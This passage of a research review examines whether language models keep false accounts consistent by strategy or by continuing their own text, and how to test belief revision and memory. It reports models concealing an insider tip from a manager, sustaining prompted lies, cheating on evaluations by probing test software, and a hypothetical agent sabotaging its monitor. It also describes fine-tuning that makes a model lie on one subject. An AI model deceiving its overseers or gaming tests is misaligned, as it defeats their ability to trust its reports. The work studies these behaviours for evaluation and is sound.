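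Myakala and colleagues separate drift from justified revision, in which new evidence causes the change. Their test applies this distinction to the user's beliefs, which an assistant has to track over 10 to 50 sessions. One of their scores compares the assistant's estimate of the user's view with the true view b_t after new evidence has changed it:

$$1-\frac{\lVert\hat{b}_t-b_t\rVert}{\lVert b_{t-1}-b_t\rVert}$$

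If the user moves from 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale of support and the assistant estimates 0.5, it scores 0.75. An assistant that still assumes 0.2 scores zero, even if its record of the user's old view is accurate. (These scores leave out a small constant that the full formula adds to avoid division by zero.) The seven models tested are now several generations old. Those that adapted most to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that kept closest to the facts missed legitimate changes of mind.

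### Storing probabilities instead of conclusions

One remedy is to store doubt along with the conclusion. In Liao and colleagues' design, BeliefMem, the agent keeps several explanations for what it has seen, each with its own probability. New evidence of strength Δ for an explanation with probability p raises it to

$$p'=\min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

The limit of 0.99 prevents the agent from becoming certain. If "API X is broken" starts at 0.5 and each timeout has a strength of 0.4, the probability rises to 0.70 after one timeout and 0.82 after two. When the agent reads its memory, it also sees the alternative explanation that the service is only limiting requests, which gives it a reason to try again.

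Liao and colleagues report the best average results among the memory systems they compared, on a test of long conversations (LoCoMo) and a test of household tasks. But the formula treats each observation as independent. Ten timeouts during one brief outage would count as ten separate reasons to think the service is broken, which repeats the mistake of counting dependent witnesses as independent.

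Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that probabilities alone can make little difference. Singh's system, Nous, updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. On three LoCoMo conversations, keeping the most recent statement worked as well as Nous, because ordinary conversations rarely contain contradictory claims from unreliable sources. On a test with contradictory and outdated claims, where Nous also estimated how reliable each statement was, it scored 100, compared with 90 for a language model that read the raw records and 67 for keeping the latest statement.

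Nous first estimated reliability from wording, which an attacker can exploit. A false statement in confident language received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore limited the rating of each statement to that of its source:

$$r=\min(r_{\text{source}},\,r_{\text{wording}})$$

An attacker who flooded the memory with false statements never succeeded against this version and always succeeded against simpler ones. The protection requires each claim to keep its source's rating through every summary, but Singh did not build that part. Without it, an agent could summarize an unreliable web page and later treat the summary as a trustworthy note of its own.

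### Keeping sources

Kwon's results are the strongest argument for saving the source of a conclusion, at least when the source is short. But the notes that restored accuracy almost completely were handmade. When a small model wrote notes under a one-sentence policy to keep whatever it would need to recompute the answer, recovery ranged from 49% to 88%, depending on the task and the model that read the notes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both writer and reader, recovery reached 100% on the arithmetic problems. Searching the full conversation for the prices worked much worse, because they appeared once and the wrong total appeared many times.

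This approach fails when the source doesn't fit in the note. When the note omitted even one item of a longer bill, Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and gave the sum as the total, without a warning, in all 96 attempts. Adding a line stating how many of the original items the note contained reduced this to 2 of 96. The small Llama model mostly ignored that line.

Zhang and colleagues also found that raw records were often at least as useful as the lessons models wrote from them. Agents that could choose between keeping records and writing lessons mostly kept the records. But the records grow without limit and eventually have to be shortened. Raw transcripts also led to unsafe actions in Liang and colleagues' experiments, so preserving the source doesn't ensure that an agent will respect its limits.

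### Deciding which notes to use

Another approach filters notes just before the agent uses them. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, had a language model assess all the notes relevant to a question, including whether each was a preference or a factual claim and how well supported it was. Fixed rules then decided which notes entered the context. One version assessed whole notes, and the other split them into parts first.

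Across four tasks, the two versions reduced failures by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points compared with inserting every retrieved note. They also increased how often the assistant overlooked useful preferences, by 7.6 and 5.3 points. The second version missed the 10-point improvement target that Liu and Ding had set in advance.

In the task closest to the curator's problem, the model received evidence that contradicted a stored claim. With all notes inserted, the stored claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases. Filtering and relabeling the notes lowered the rate only to 82–85%, while the model never made this error without memory. None of the tested labels reliably prevented the error once the wrong note was in the model's context. Leaving the note out prevented it, but an agent can do that only if it recognizes the conflict before it answers.

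### Where memory improves accuracy

Memory helps when it supplies information the model would otherwise lack. On ALFWorld, a text-based test of household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with raw records of successful attempts in its context. Lessons the model wrote using three existing memory systems helped less, raising completion to between 58% and 85%.

Written lessons can also help, especially at first. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, four newer models worked through a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles while controlling their own memories, and they could inspect, revise or delete any note.

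| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four became more accurate before they declined. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better than it had without memory.

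## False accounts kept consistent: strategy or continuation

The wrong notes in an agent's memory are mostly honest mistakes, but a model may also repeat a claim that its own context shows to be false. Suppose the curator's assistant never opened the archive on Monday but told her that it had. On Friday, with the whole exchange in its context, it repeats the claim. It may be doing so because a contradiction would expose it, or it may simply be continuing a text that already contains the claim.

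Strategic consistency means keeping statements in line with one another to avoid the consequences of being caught in a contradiction. Whether the assistant repeats its claim strategically or just continues from what it said before, the repetition isn't evidence that it opened the archive. But a strategic assistant would be most consistent when the curator was checking most closely, which is when she would be most inclined to trust a consistent account.

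### What each explanation predicts

A strategic agent weighs the benefit b of changing its story against the expected cost. If the questioner would notice a contradiction with probability d, and this would cost the agent K, it keeps its story when

$$dK>b$$

With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 1, it keeps the story whenever the chance of detection is above 10%. Agreement should therefore be high when the curator has a transcript of Monday's conversation and lower when she has no record of it. Continuation predicts no such difference, provided that the assistant's own context contains Monday's answer both times. The quantity to measure is

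$$\Delta=P(\text{agree}\mid\text{questioner can check})-P(\text{agree}\mid\text{questioner cannot check})$$

If the assistant repeated its story in 90 of 100 conversations when the curator had a transcript and in 60 of 100 when she didn't, continuation alone would not explain the 30-point difference. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because an agent facing the consequences described above would keep its story whether the chance of detection was 50% or 90%. A test that compared those two levels would miss the strategy.

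A positive difference can mislead too, because the researcher has to tell the model about the transcript. The model may take "The curator will compare your answers" as a request for matching answers, just as GPT-4o may have taken "Note that your previous answer was 6" as a hint.

Training can also make a falsehood stable without any record or strategy. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 1,500 questions and answers, in which the 300 answers on one subject were misleading. On average, the trained model gave false answers to 64.72% of test questions on that subject and 2.98% of those on other subjects, counting only questions that the original model could answer. A model like this may well repeat a false answer in a new conversation, where it has no earlier statement to stay consistent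 with.

### Liars and truth-tellers in repeated interviews

Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall argued in 1999 that truth-tellers can be expected to change their stories more than liars do, although people commonly take a change of story as a sign of lying. Truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, leaving out some details and adding others, while liars memorize a story and repeat it because they know that contradictions are dangerous. Psychologists call this the repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis.

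Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) compared ten pairs of people who had eaten lunch together with ten pairs who had invented a lunch as an alibi. Interviewers questioned each person twice. Partners in lying pairs agreed with each other more than partners in truthful pairs did. Individual liars were as consistent between interviews as truth-tellers. The truth-tellers added more new details in the second interview, but in an earlier experiment by Granhag and Strömwall the liars added more, so new details are not a reliable sign of lying or truthfulness.

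Later work supports the finding about individual liars. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a preprint, combines 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It gives the gap in consistency between truth-tellers and liars in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that truth-tellers were more consistent. The last column converts each gap into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread.

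| What the researchers compared | Gap | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Successive statements by one person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

For successive statements, the data were almost ten times more probable if liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent than if they differed. The estimate for groups is too uncertain to favor either possibility. Only comparing statements with outside evidence distinguished liars from truth-tellers well, especially when interviewers revealed that evidence late or gradually.

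The timing of disclosure matters because liars adjust to what they think the interviewer knows. In a 2005 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, guilty participants stole a wallet from a briefcase, while innocent ones moved the briefcase as they looked for a film. When interviewers disclosed evidence such as fingerprints early, the liars' statements fit it as well as the truth-tellers' did. When interviewers held it back, the liars contradicted it more often. Fitting their statements to the disclosed evidence is strategic consistency as defined above.

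Liars can prepare only for the questions they expect. Aldert Vrij and colleagues found in 2009 that pairs who had invented a lunch contradicted each other more than truthful pairs did when the interviewer asked something unexpected, such as who finished eating first. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, attribute liars' consistency in earlier studies to a strategy of repeating themselves. A weakness of most of this research is that the experimenters told students to lie about trivial offenses, while a real suspect has more to lose and hasn't been given permission to lie.

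Consistency is a better guide to accuracy when the witness is honest. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Details they gave both times were 95% accurate, compared with 93% for details they gave only the first time and 87% for details they gave only the second time. Contradictory details were rare, but only 49% of them were accurate. Additions and omissions are therefore much weaker signs of error than contradictions.

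A model with its earlier answers in its context doesn't have to reconstruct anything. It can repeat a true account as exactly as a false one, so it may never show the variation that Granhag and Strömwall expected from honest people. Liars in human studies often report that they planned to stick to their story, which is a reason to suspect strategy. Models don't provide comparable evidence, because a model may make up its later description of its plan when asked.

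### Models that keep up a false account

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a simulated company. Their prompt contained no instruction to lie. GPT-4 received an insider tip about a merger, made a trade and reported the trade to its fictional boss without disclosing the tip. It was then asked whether it had known about the merger announcement beforehand.

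In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) objects to inferring an intent to deceive from this behavior. The experimenters had given GPT-4 its role and put it under pressure to perform, and different instructions substantially changed how often it made the trade. Once GPT-4 had written a report that left out the tip, that report was part of the context for what it wrote next. A denial would match the report whether GPT-4 was protecting itself or continuing the text.

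Vaugrante and colleagues measured how long false accounts last in several models, all now well behind the newest. They told the models to deceive consistently on trivia, translation and mathematics tasks. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the model could normally answer the question. After an unrelated task, they asked a follow-up question.

| Model | Deceptive first answers | Deceptive again at the follow-up | Share of those consistent with the first answer |
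|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42–53% | – | up to 87.61% |
| o1 | 70.53% | 91.12% | 75.36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B | 80–99% | 7–8% | 47–59% |

The 87.61% covers only cases where GPT-4o deceived a second time. By the same figures, o1 kept its false account intact after about 69% of its deceptive first answers (0.9112 × 0.7536), and Gemini and Llama did so after at most 5%.

These results are weak evidence for strategy. The models were prompted to be consistent, so the results partly measure how well each model followed an instruction. In the translation and mathematics tasks, the follow-up questions also included the false answer, which made that answer easier to continue. Nobody varied whether the questioner could notice a contradiction.

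Gemini and Llama usually stopped deceiving even though their false answers were still in the context, which also counts against continuation as a complete explanation. This doesn't mean they had become honest. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble combining the task's steps, which were to recall the instruction, return to the earlier falsehood and build on it.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found that asking a model whether it had done anything prohibited was not a dependable way to find out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that cheated on its tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems that were not the target, and some probed the test software for the answer. A separate record of a model's actions would give testers something to check its answers against, as the fingerprints did for Hartwig's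 interviewers.

A false denial doesn't show why the model gave it. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that many apparent examples of strategic deception could be reflexive responses, and that this problem also affects methods that ask a model follow-up questions. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the software monitoring it. The agent might be scheming, it might be confused, or it might have made an ordinary mistake, and each cause needs a different fix.

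Some researchers avoid the question of intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as lying when its response differs from its belief, whether or not that belief is accurate. Anthropic used scenarios from this test in a collection of about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. Researchers question the model in a neutral context, then put it under pressure, for instance by having it represent someone, and check whether its answers contradict each other.

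The neutral answer is useful because the pressured conversation can't have influenced it. Anthropic's description also mentions models "doubling down when challenged." This is weaker evidence of deception, because Kumaran and colleagues' experiment showed that a model that can see its earlier answer tends to keep it even when it has nothing to hide.

### A secret number that nobody had chosen

Shkolnikov's own experiments test whether a model's later report can reveal an earlier decision. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." The models were later asked which option they had chosen.

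Up to that question, every repetition of the game had the same text and the same weights, so the model's internal state was the same too. The models' answers were spread across the ten options, and those differences can only have arisen when the software sampled the answer. When the models replied "DONE," they had not yet made the choices they later reported.

The result changed once a choice was in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and left it in the context, later answers followed it in about 99% of separate continuations from the same point. The models' explanations also followed it, so a model could give a reason that had played no part in its choice.

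A similar correction applies to a study by Yifan Luo and colleagues. They asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov found the same apparent drift when no choice existed, and almost none when the prompt stated the choice.

Persistence in a false account is therefore weak evidence of strategy by itself. If a strategic model always kept its story and continuation alone kept it 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a stable story would be 1/0.99, or about 1.01. But 99% is probably near the upper limit for continuation alone, because no number in the game was more correct than another. A false claim about a trade, by contrast, conflicts with a record of the trade, and Gemini and Llama abandoned most of their false answers on questions they could answer correctly.

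Even a model's first false statement may not need a motive. In another experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes/no questions about it. The models sometimes answered falsely even when they gave the true answer a higher probability. The sampling settings usually ruled out a false answer, but when they allowed one, about one sampled answer in five was false. A model could thus say something false by chance and then keep to it, much as GPT-4 invented factors to support a wrong opening answer about a prime number. However, the evidence for these two steps comes from separate experiments, and the one on keeping to a statement used arbitrary choices.

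Both models reliably kept a secret when the prompt supplied it, so none of this shows that models can't keep one. A model that reasons privately before it replies could also write a choice down in that reasoning, and the choice would persist for as long as the software kept the reasoning in the context.

### Concealment and what the recipient knows

Shkolnikov also found an effect that continuing an earlier lie can't explain. In a reconstruction of Scheurer and colleagues' scenario, a trading system called Alpha has traded on a confidential tip, and a manager named Amy asks whether non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement. In one version, Amy knows only what is in Alpha's report, while in the other she has already seen the tip. The report's content doesn't affect the profits in either version.

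Gemma's preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Alpha had made no false statement earlier in the conversation, so there was no lie to continue. The difference is in the direction expected from strategy, since a lie could not work when Amy already knew.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how Amy phrased the question.

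| Form of the question | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" admits the tip | 59 points | 25 points |
| "No" admits the tip | 8 points | 1 point |

Averaging the two rows cancels out a simple preference for "yes" or "no," but the wording could still explain the effect. The version in which Amy knows includes the statement that "the merger was communicated to you before it was public." This nearly answers her question and may have made the truthful answer more likely regardless of what Amy knew. A follow-up with different descriptions of her knowledge was inconclusive. In the first run, the models failed checks of whether they understood the setup, and the revised version did not establish that the effect came from Amy's beliefs.

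Other results fit poorly with a model pursuing its role's goal. A trader that wants profits should conceal the tip less if concealment would forfeit the gains. But telling Alpha to maximize returns increased concealment in both situations, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. This comparison was exploratory, and checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood which answer would cost them money.

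Shkolnikov then tested whether models conceal more when given a tactic as well as a motive. One prompt gave Alpha the aim of preserving its gains and warned that disclosure would forfeit them. A second added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis, which raised concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

When the models reasoned before answering, their reasoning already stated the eventual answer in about 87% of cases, so the comparison partly measured their consistency with that statement. After Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before that point, the gap was still about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

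The experiment with Amy is the best evidence here for a strategic element, but it concerns a single answer. A model must be sensitive to what a listener knows in order to be strategically consistent, but it could have that sensitivity without ever managing its contradictions. To test for strategic consistency, researchers would have to put a false statement by Alpha in the context and vary whether Amy still had access to that statement.

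*LH-Deception* (2025) has a setting that could be adapted for this. One agent works through a long series of connected tasks, while a supervisor agent evaluates its reports and tracks the collaboration over time. If researchers erased the supervisor's record in half the runs and told the first agent they had done so, they could see whether its reports were less consistent in those runs.

### Contradiction as a sign of deception

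Other researchers instead treat contradiction as a sign of deception. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of invented people and who could contact whom. If A could contact B and B could contact C, then A could contact C. The models had to say whether the first person in a chain could contact the last. In some lists, one link was missing, so the answer was no.

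After a question with a missing link, the researchers asked about a shorter stretch of the same chain that included the gap. A model that said yes to the long question and no to the short one had contradicted itself. Wu and colleagues reason that an easy question reveals what a model believes, while a model that was merely mistaken would get both wrong. Their score for deceptive behavior is

$$\delta=P(\text{wrong on the long question and right on the short one})$$

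A second score, for deceptive intention, compares accuracy on complete and broken chains:

$$\rho=\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{complete chain})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{broken chain})}$$

The full method also asks each question in reverse, so that a preference for the word "yes" cancels out. Both scores generally rose as the lists grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone can establish deception, since the first might reflect guessing on hard questions and the second a systematic mistake. They treat high values on both as strong evidence of it.

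However, limited ability can also produce high values of both δ and ρ. Suppose a model answers yes whenever it doesn't detect a gap. It detects 60% of the gaps in long lists and 95% in short ones, and it never reports a gap that isn't there. If its successes on the two questions are independent, δ is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and ρ is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. On a still longer list, where it detects only 30% of the gaps, δ rises to 0.67 and ρ to 1.20. Both scores rise, and ρ always has the same sign, although the model has no hidden aim and all its wrong answers come from gaps it failed to detect.

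Some of Wu and colleagues' own results fit the explanation that the models were losing track. Contradictions appeared with 5 people in the weaker model phi-4 but only with 20 in stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers added a user's strong intuition that a path existed, two models said more often that it did, but they contradicted themselves about as often as before. The rate of contradiction depended mainly on the length of the list.

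Shkolnikov adds that the second answer shows what a model favors after an easier question, which may differ from what it favored before. It is also unclear what a model would gain by misleading anyone about who can contact whom.

The score would also miss the most skilled strategic liars, because they would avoid contradicting themselves. The short question comes in the same conversation, so the model can see its first answer, and pressure to stay consistent would lead it to say yes again. Under this score, a model that makes a mistake and then gets the easier question right counts as deceptive, while one that repeats its false answer does not.

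## Evaluations that separate truth-tracking from consistency pressure

Simpler measures share the weakness of Wu and colleagues' deception score. A consistency score rises when a model repeats a wrong answer and falls when it corrects one. A flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a challenge, counts correcting a wrong answer the same as giving up a right one.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and get 700 right. A user then objects to every answer, and each model changes 200 of them, so both have a flip rate of 20%. One model changes 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones and ends with 860 right. The other changes 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones and ends with 540 right.

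### What a single score leaves out

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, proposed a score that gives no credit for repeating a wrong answer. They challenged six models over eight rounds with messages such as "Are you sure?" If s_i is 1 when the model's answer is right in round i and 0 when it is wrong, the position-weighted score is

$$f^{\gamma}(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}s_i\gamma^i,\qquad 0<\gamma<\tfrac12$$

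The limit on γ makes each round count for more than all later rounds combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that is wrong only in the second round (1, 0, 1, 1) scores 1.22, while a model that is wrong only in the last round (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 1.56, although both were right in three of the four rounds.

Li and colleagues value stability because people may rely on these systems in medicine, education and law. A teaching assistant should stand by a correct explanation when a student suggests a wrong one, and changing an answer early can do more harm than changing it later. The researchers accept that a model should ideally correct its mistakes. But their score covers only questions the model first answered correctly, so it excludes corrections of wrong first answers, and a model that never changed an answer would get the highest possible score.

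Their remedy puts the model's confidence score next to each earlier answer in its context. This kept accuracy at about 75% through all eight rounds, but it would give a model that is confident in a wrong answer another reason to keep that answer.

Flip rates can count correct updates as failures and miss accommodation that doesn't involve a flip. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applied the flip measure from an earlier benchmark, SYCON, to 55 conversations designed to test whether GPT-5.6 Luna updates on new evidence. The model changed sides in 25 of them, and an automated judge found that 14 of those changes were correct updates. The judge also faulted 9 of the 30 conversations without a flip, because the model had accommodated the user throughout. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts aren't ground truth. When they repeated another benchmark, SycEval,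 using a different grader changed the number of flagged replies from 40 to 93, although the answers were identical.

A model can also stop defending an answer without adopting another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared emotional with simple pushback on a small Qwen model. The odds ratio was 0.41 when only flips counted and 1.47 when abandoned answers counted too. The second ratio was not statistically significant, but a researcher who used only one count could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

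The least a researcher should do is report changes separately for right and wrong first answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this with two rates:

$$\alpha_{\text{adv}}=P(\text{second wrong}\mid\text{first right}),\qquad \alpha_{\text{cor}}=P(\text{second right}\mid\text{first wrong})$$

If A is the accuracy of the first answers, the accuracy of the second answers is A(1 − α_adv) + (1 − A)α_cor. A challenge therefore makes the model more accurate only if

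$$(1-A)\,\alpha_{\text{cor}}>A\,\alpha_{\text{adv}}$$

For revision to improve the accuracy of a model that starts at 90%, the model has to correct its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it gives up its right ones. Many models are far less selective than that. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), simulated peers who were all wrong increased harmful answer changes much more than peers who were all right increased beneficial ones.

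### Building the test

These two rates show whether a model's changes are good or bad, but not what causes them. To find the cause, a researcher has to control what the model sees before it answers again.

The test starts with questions that have known answers, and with several fresh answers from the model to each, because a single right answer may be luck. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four peers all disagreed with their answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up 14.7% of the right answers they had kept when a single wrong peer disagreed, and 73.4% of their other right answers. Many of those other answers were probably guesses.

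The researcher then asks each question again and varies three things:

- The first answer is right or wrong.
- The model's own answer is visible, hidden, replaced by a planted answer, or credited to another source.
- The second prompt contains no new evidence, sound evidence or unsound evidence.

This gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 conditions. The second prompt should otherwise be identical across conditions. Huang and Zhang's SycoLens already varies several of these factors in one protocol.

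| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Two fresh answers, checked against the key | Knowledge and errors that recur without a record |
| Own answer shown or hidden | Everything the visible answer adds, including any useful information in it |
| Same answer credited to the model or to a source of equal stated accuracy | The weight an answer gets for being the model's own |
| Planted right answer or planted wrong one | Whether the model resists a false record more than a true one |
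| Sound evidence or none | Openness to evidence |
| Sound or unsound evidence of the same length and tone | Ability to judge evidence |
| Effect of sound evidence with the answer shown or hidden | Whether the record blocks corrections |

The questions a model gets right are mostly easier than the ones it gets wrong, and it may keep more of its right answers for that reason alone. Researchers can rule out this explanation by deciding at random whether to plant a right or a wrong answer to each question. Planting also provides more wrong answers to study when a model is very accurate, since such a model may get only 50 of 1,000 questions wrong.

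However, a planted answer isn't quite the same as a chosen one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this point about experiments in which a prompt hints at an answer and the model later explains that answer. If the model had resisted the hint, it is justifying an answer it never chose, so its explanation can't be a report on its decision. A researcher can measure how much this matters by planting a copy of an answer the model itself gave and comparing the results.

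Comparing sources is also easy to get wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found no bias toward an answer credited to another model, but they also changed the information about its accuracy. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) presented the same wrong claim, in identical words, as the model's own thought, a user message, the output of a tool or an entry in memory. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 cases when it appeared only as the model's own thought, but in 87% of cases when it also appeared as an entry in memory.

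Two features of this experiment limit what the result shows. The versions with an outside source repeated the claim in a new message, while the baseline did not, so part of the increase may come from the repetition. A fairer baseline would repeat the claim under the model's own name. Chen and colleagues also counted a correction only if the model named and rejected the error, but models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Changing the source did not improve their final answers. A test of consistency pressure therefore has to score the final answer as well as the comments on the earlier claim.

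### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right. It then answers each question again with a relevant reference text, which is the condition with sound evidence. One version of the second prompt shows the model its first answer, and the other hides it.

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers kept | 630 of 700 (90%) | 686 of 700 (98%) |
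| Wrong first answers kept | 120 of 300 (40%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
| Consistency | 75% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the second answers | 81% | 73% |
| Likelihood ratio of keeping an answer | 2.25 | 1.15 |

Showing the model the first answer stops it from changing 56 right answers to wrong ones, but also from correcting 135 wrong answers, so it ends with 79 fewer right answers. Consistency rises by 19 percentage points and accuracy falls by 8.

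The likelihood ratios in the last row imply that a kept answer has an 84% chance of being right when the model can't see its first answer and a 73% chance when it can. The chance was already 70% before the user asked again.

The position-weighted score would wrongly rank the version with the first answer visible above the version with it hidden. The score covers only the 700 questions that the model first answered correctly, and the model keeps more of those answers when it can see them. With γ = 0.4 and one follow-up, the average score is 1.39 when the first answer is visible and 1.36 when it is hidden.

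The example needs the reference texts because, without new information, fresh answers to the same prompt differ only by chance. If the model gets a question right with probability p, then right followed by wrong and wrong followed by right each have probability p(1 − p). On average, these changes cancel out and accuracy stays at 70%, so the rise to 81% in the hidden version must come from the texts. A condition without evidence is a check on the experiment, because if accuracy also rises there, the new wording of the prompt is probably helping the model.

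A change in consistency alone can't show whether the model gave its earlier answer too much weight, because that answer may be useful evidence and some extra agreement can be reasonable. The fall in accuracy from 81% to 73% is more informative. Seeing an earlier answer shouldn't make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, since it could always ignore that answer. The fall therefore shows that the model gave its earlier answer too much weight or used it badly in some other way. Crediting the same answers to another source would show how much of the fall depends on presenting them as the model's own.

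### Resistance and openness to evidence

Hussain and Nielbo tested methods for making models less conformist, using both wrong and right peers. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it replaces when its peers are right. When the instructions required an immediate answer, every significant gain in resistance came with a loss of receptivity. The strongest earlier method, which asks the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Testing with only wrong peers would have made this method look like an improvement.

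Reasoning step by step before answering was the exception, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but only on the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On graduate-level science questions and factual questions that depend on recall, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's explanation that an instruction can only change how much weight the model gives its own answer relative to its peers', while a sound derivation adds new evidence.

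Training can cause the same tradeoff. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep right answers when a user insisted on wrong ones. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B then gave up its right answers 33 points less often, but it was also about 50 points less likely to correct its wrong answers when given good evidence. Training models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

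Ma and colleagues also presented the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The models corrected 7 to 15 points fewer of their wrong answers when it was presented as the user's claim. But all the evidence in the test supported the right answer, so a model that copied whatever it read would have corrected every wrong answer. The full test therefore needs unsound evidence too. When Hussain and Nielbo added a one-line reason to the peers' wrong answer, the share of right MMLU answers that the models abandoned rose from 22.8% to 24.9%.

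### Testing memory

Memory needs a slightly different comparison, because a note may be the only evidence a model has left. The clearest case is one in which the source of the note is still available. Suppose the curator's assistant reads an archive extract that gives 1869 and misreads it when it writes the note, "The canal opened in 1867." If a later session contains both the extract and the note, the note adds no information. The excess weight that the assistant gives it is

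$$M=P(1867\mid\text{extract and note})-P(1867\mid\text{extract alone})$$

*Lessons from Luck* used this kind of comparison to show that a saved lesson can make a model count one chance failure twice.

The researcher then removes the extract. The assistant may now reasonably follow the note, so the researcher varies the source given for the date. One version says the date came from the archive's catalogue, one says it was a guess, and one gives no source. An assistant that tracks the truth should follow the catalogue note most often. If it follows all three equally often, it isn't using the source.

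A test of an assistant's memory must include some correct notes, because a test with only false notes would reward the assistant for ignoring its memory. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026) tests an assistant that uses a person's gaze and stores its interpretations. All three retrieved interpretations were wrong in 648 cases and right in 714. The study compares each answer with one given without any history. A harmful flip is an answer that is right without the history and wrong with it, and a helpful flip is the reverse.

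The study divides the number of harmful flips by all 648 cases, including those the assistant got wrong without its history. An assistant that is right in 60% of these cases without its history can't have a harmful flip rate above 60%, so the rates of two assistants are hard to compare unless we also know how accurate each one is without its history.

Tests of filters that remove bad notes need another control, because a model may do better simply from having less to read. Liu and Ding therefore compared one of their filters with versions that inserted the same number of notes, chosen either at random or by relevance. Their filter led to fewer errors than these versions on questions of objective fact in the main benchmark, but not on their development tests. Liao and colleagues instead removed one part of their memory system at a time. One version kept only the most probable explanation,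 and another kept all the explanations without their probabilities. This separates the effect of losing the alternatives from the effect of losing the uncertainty about them.

A memory test also has to establish when a change is appropriate. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) checks whether a system distinguishes evidence from a mere mention. For example, the assistant should keep its date if the curator writes that a visitor asked about 1871, but revise it if the archive issues a correction. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the size of a change alone cannot identify a false memory. The researcher has to decide beforehand how a sound memory would respond. Removing an irrelevant detail from a question, for instance, should leave the answer unchanged.

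Even the label "unsupported" can be wrong. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found support in the earlier history for nearly 60% of the notes whose attached citations were insufficient. It also found notes that combined individually plausible facts into a claim that none of the evidence supported. Models that checked the notes rejected such claims inconsistently, and more detailed checking sometimes rejected valid notes.

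### Testing for strategy

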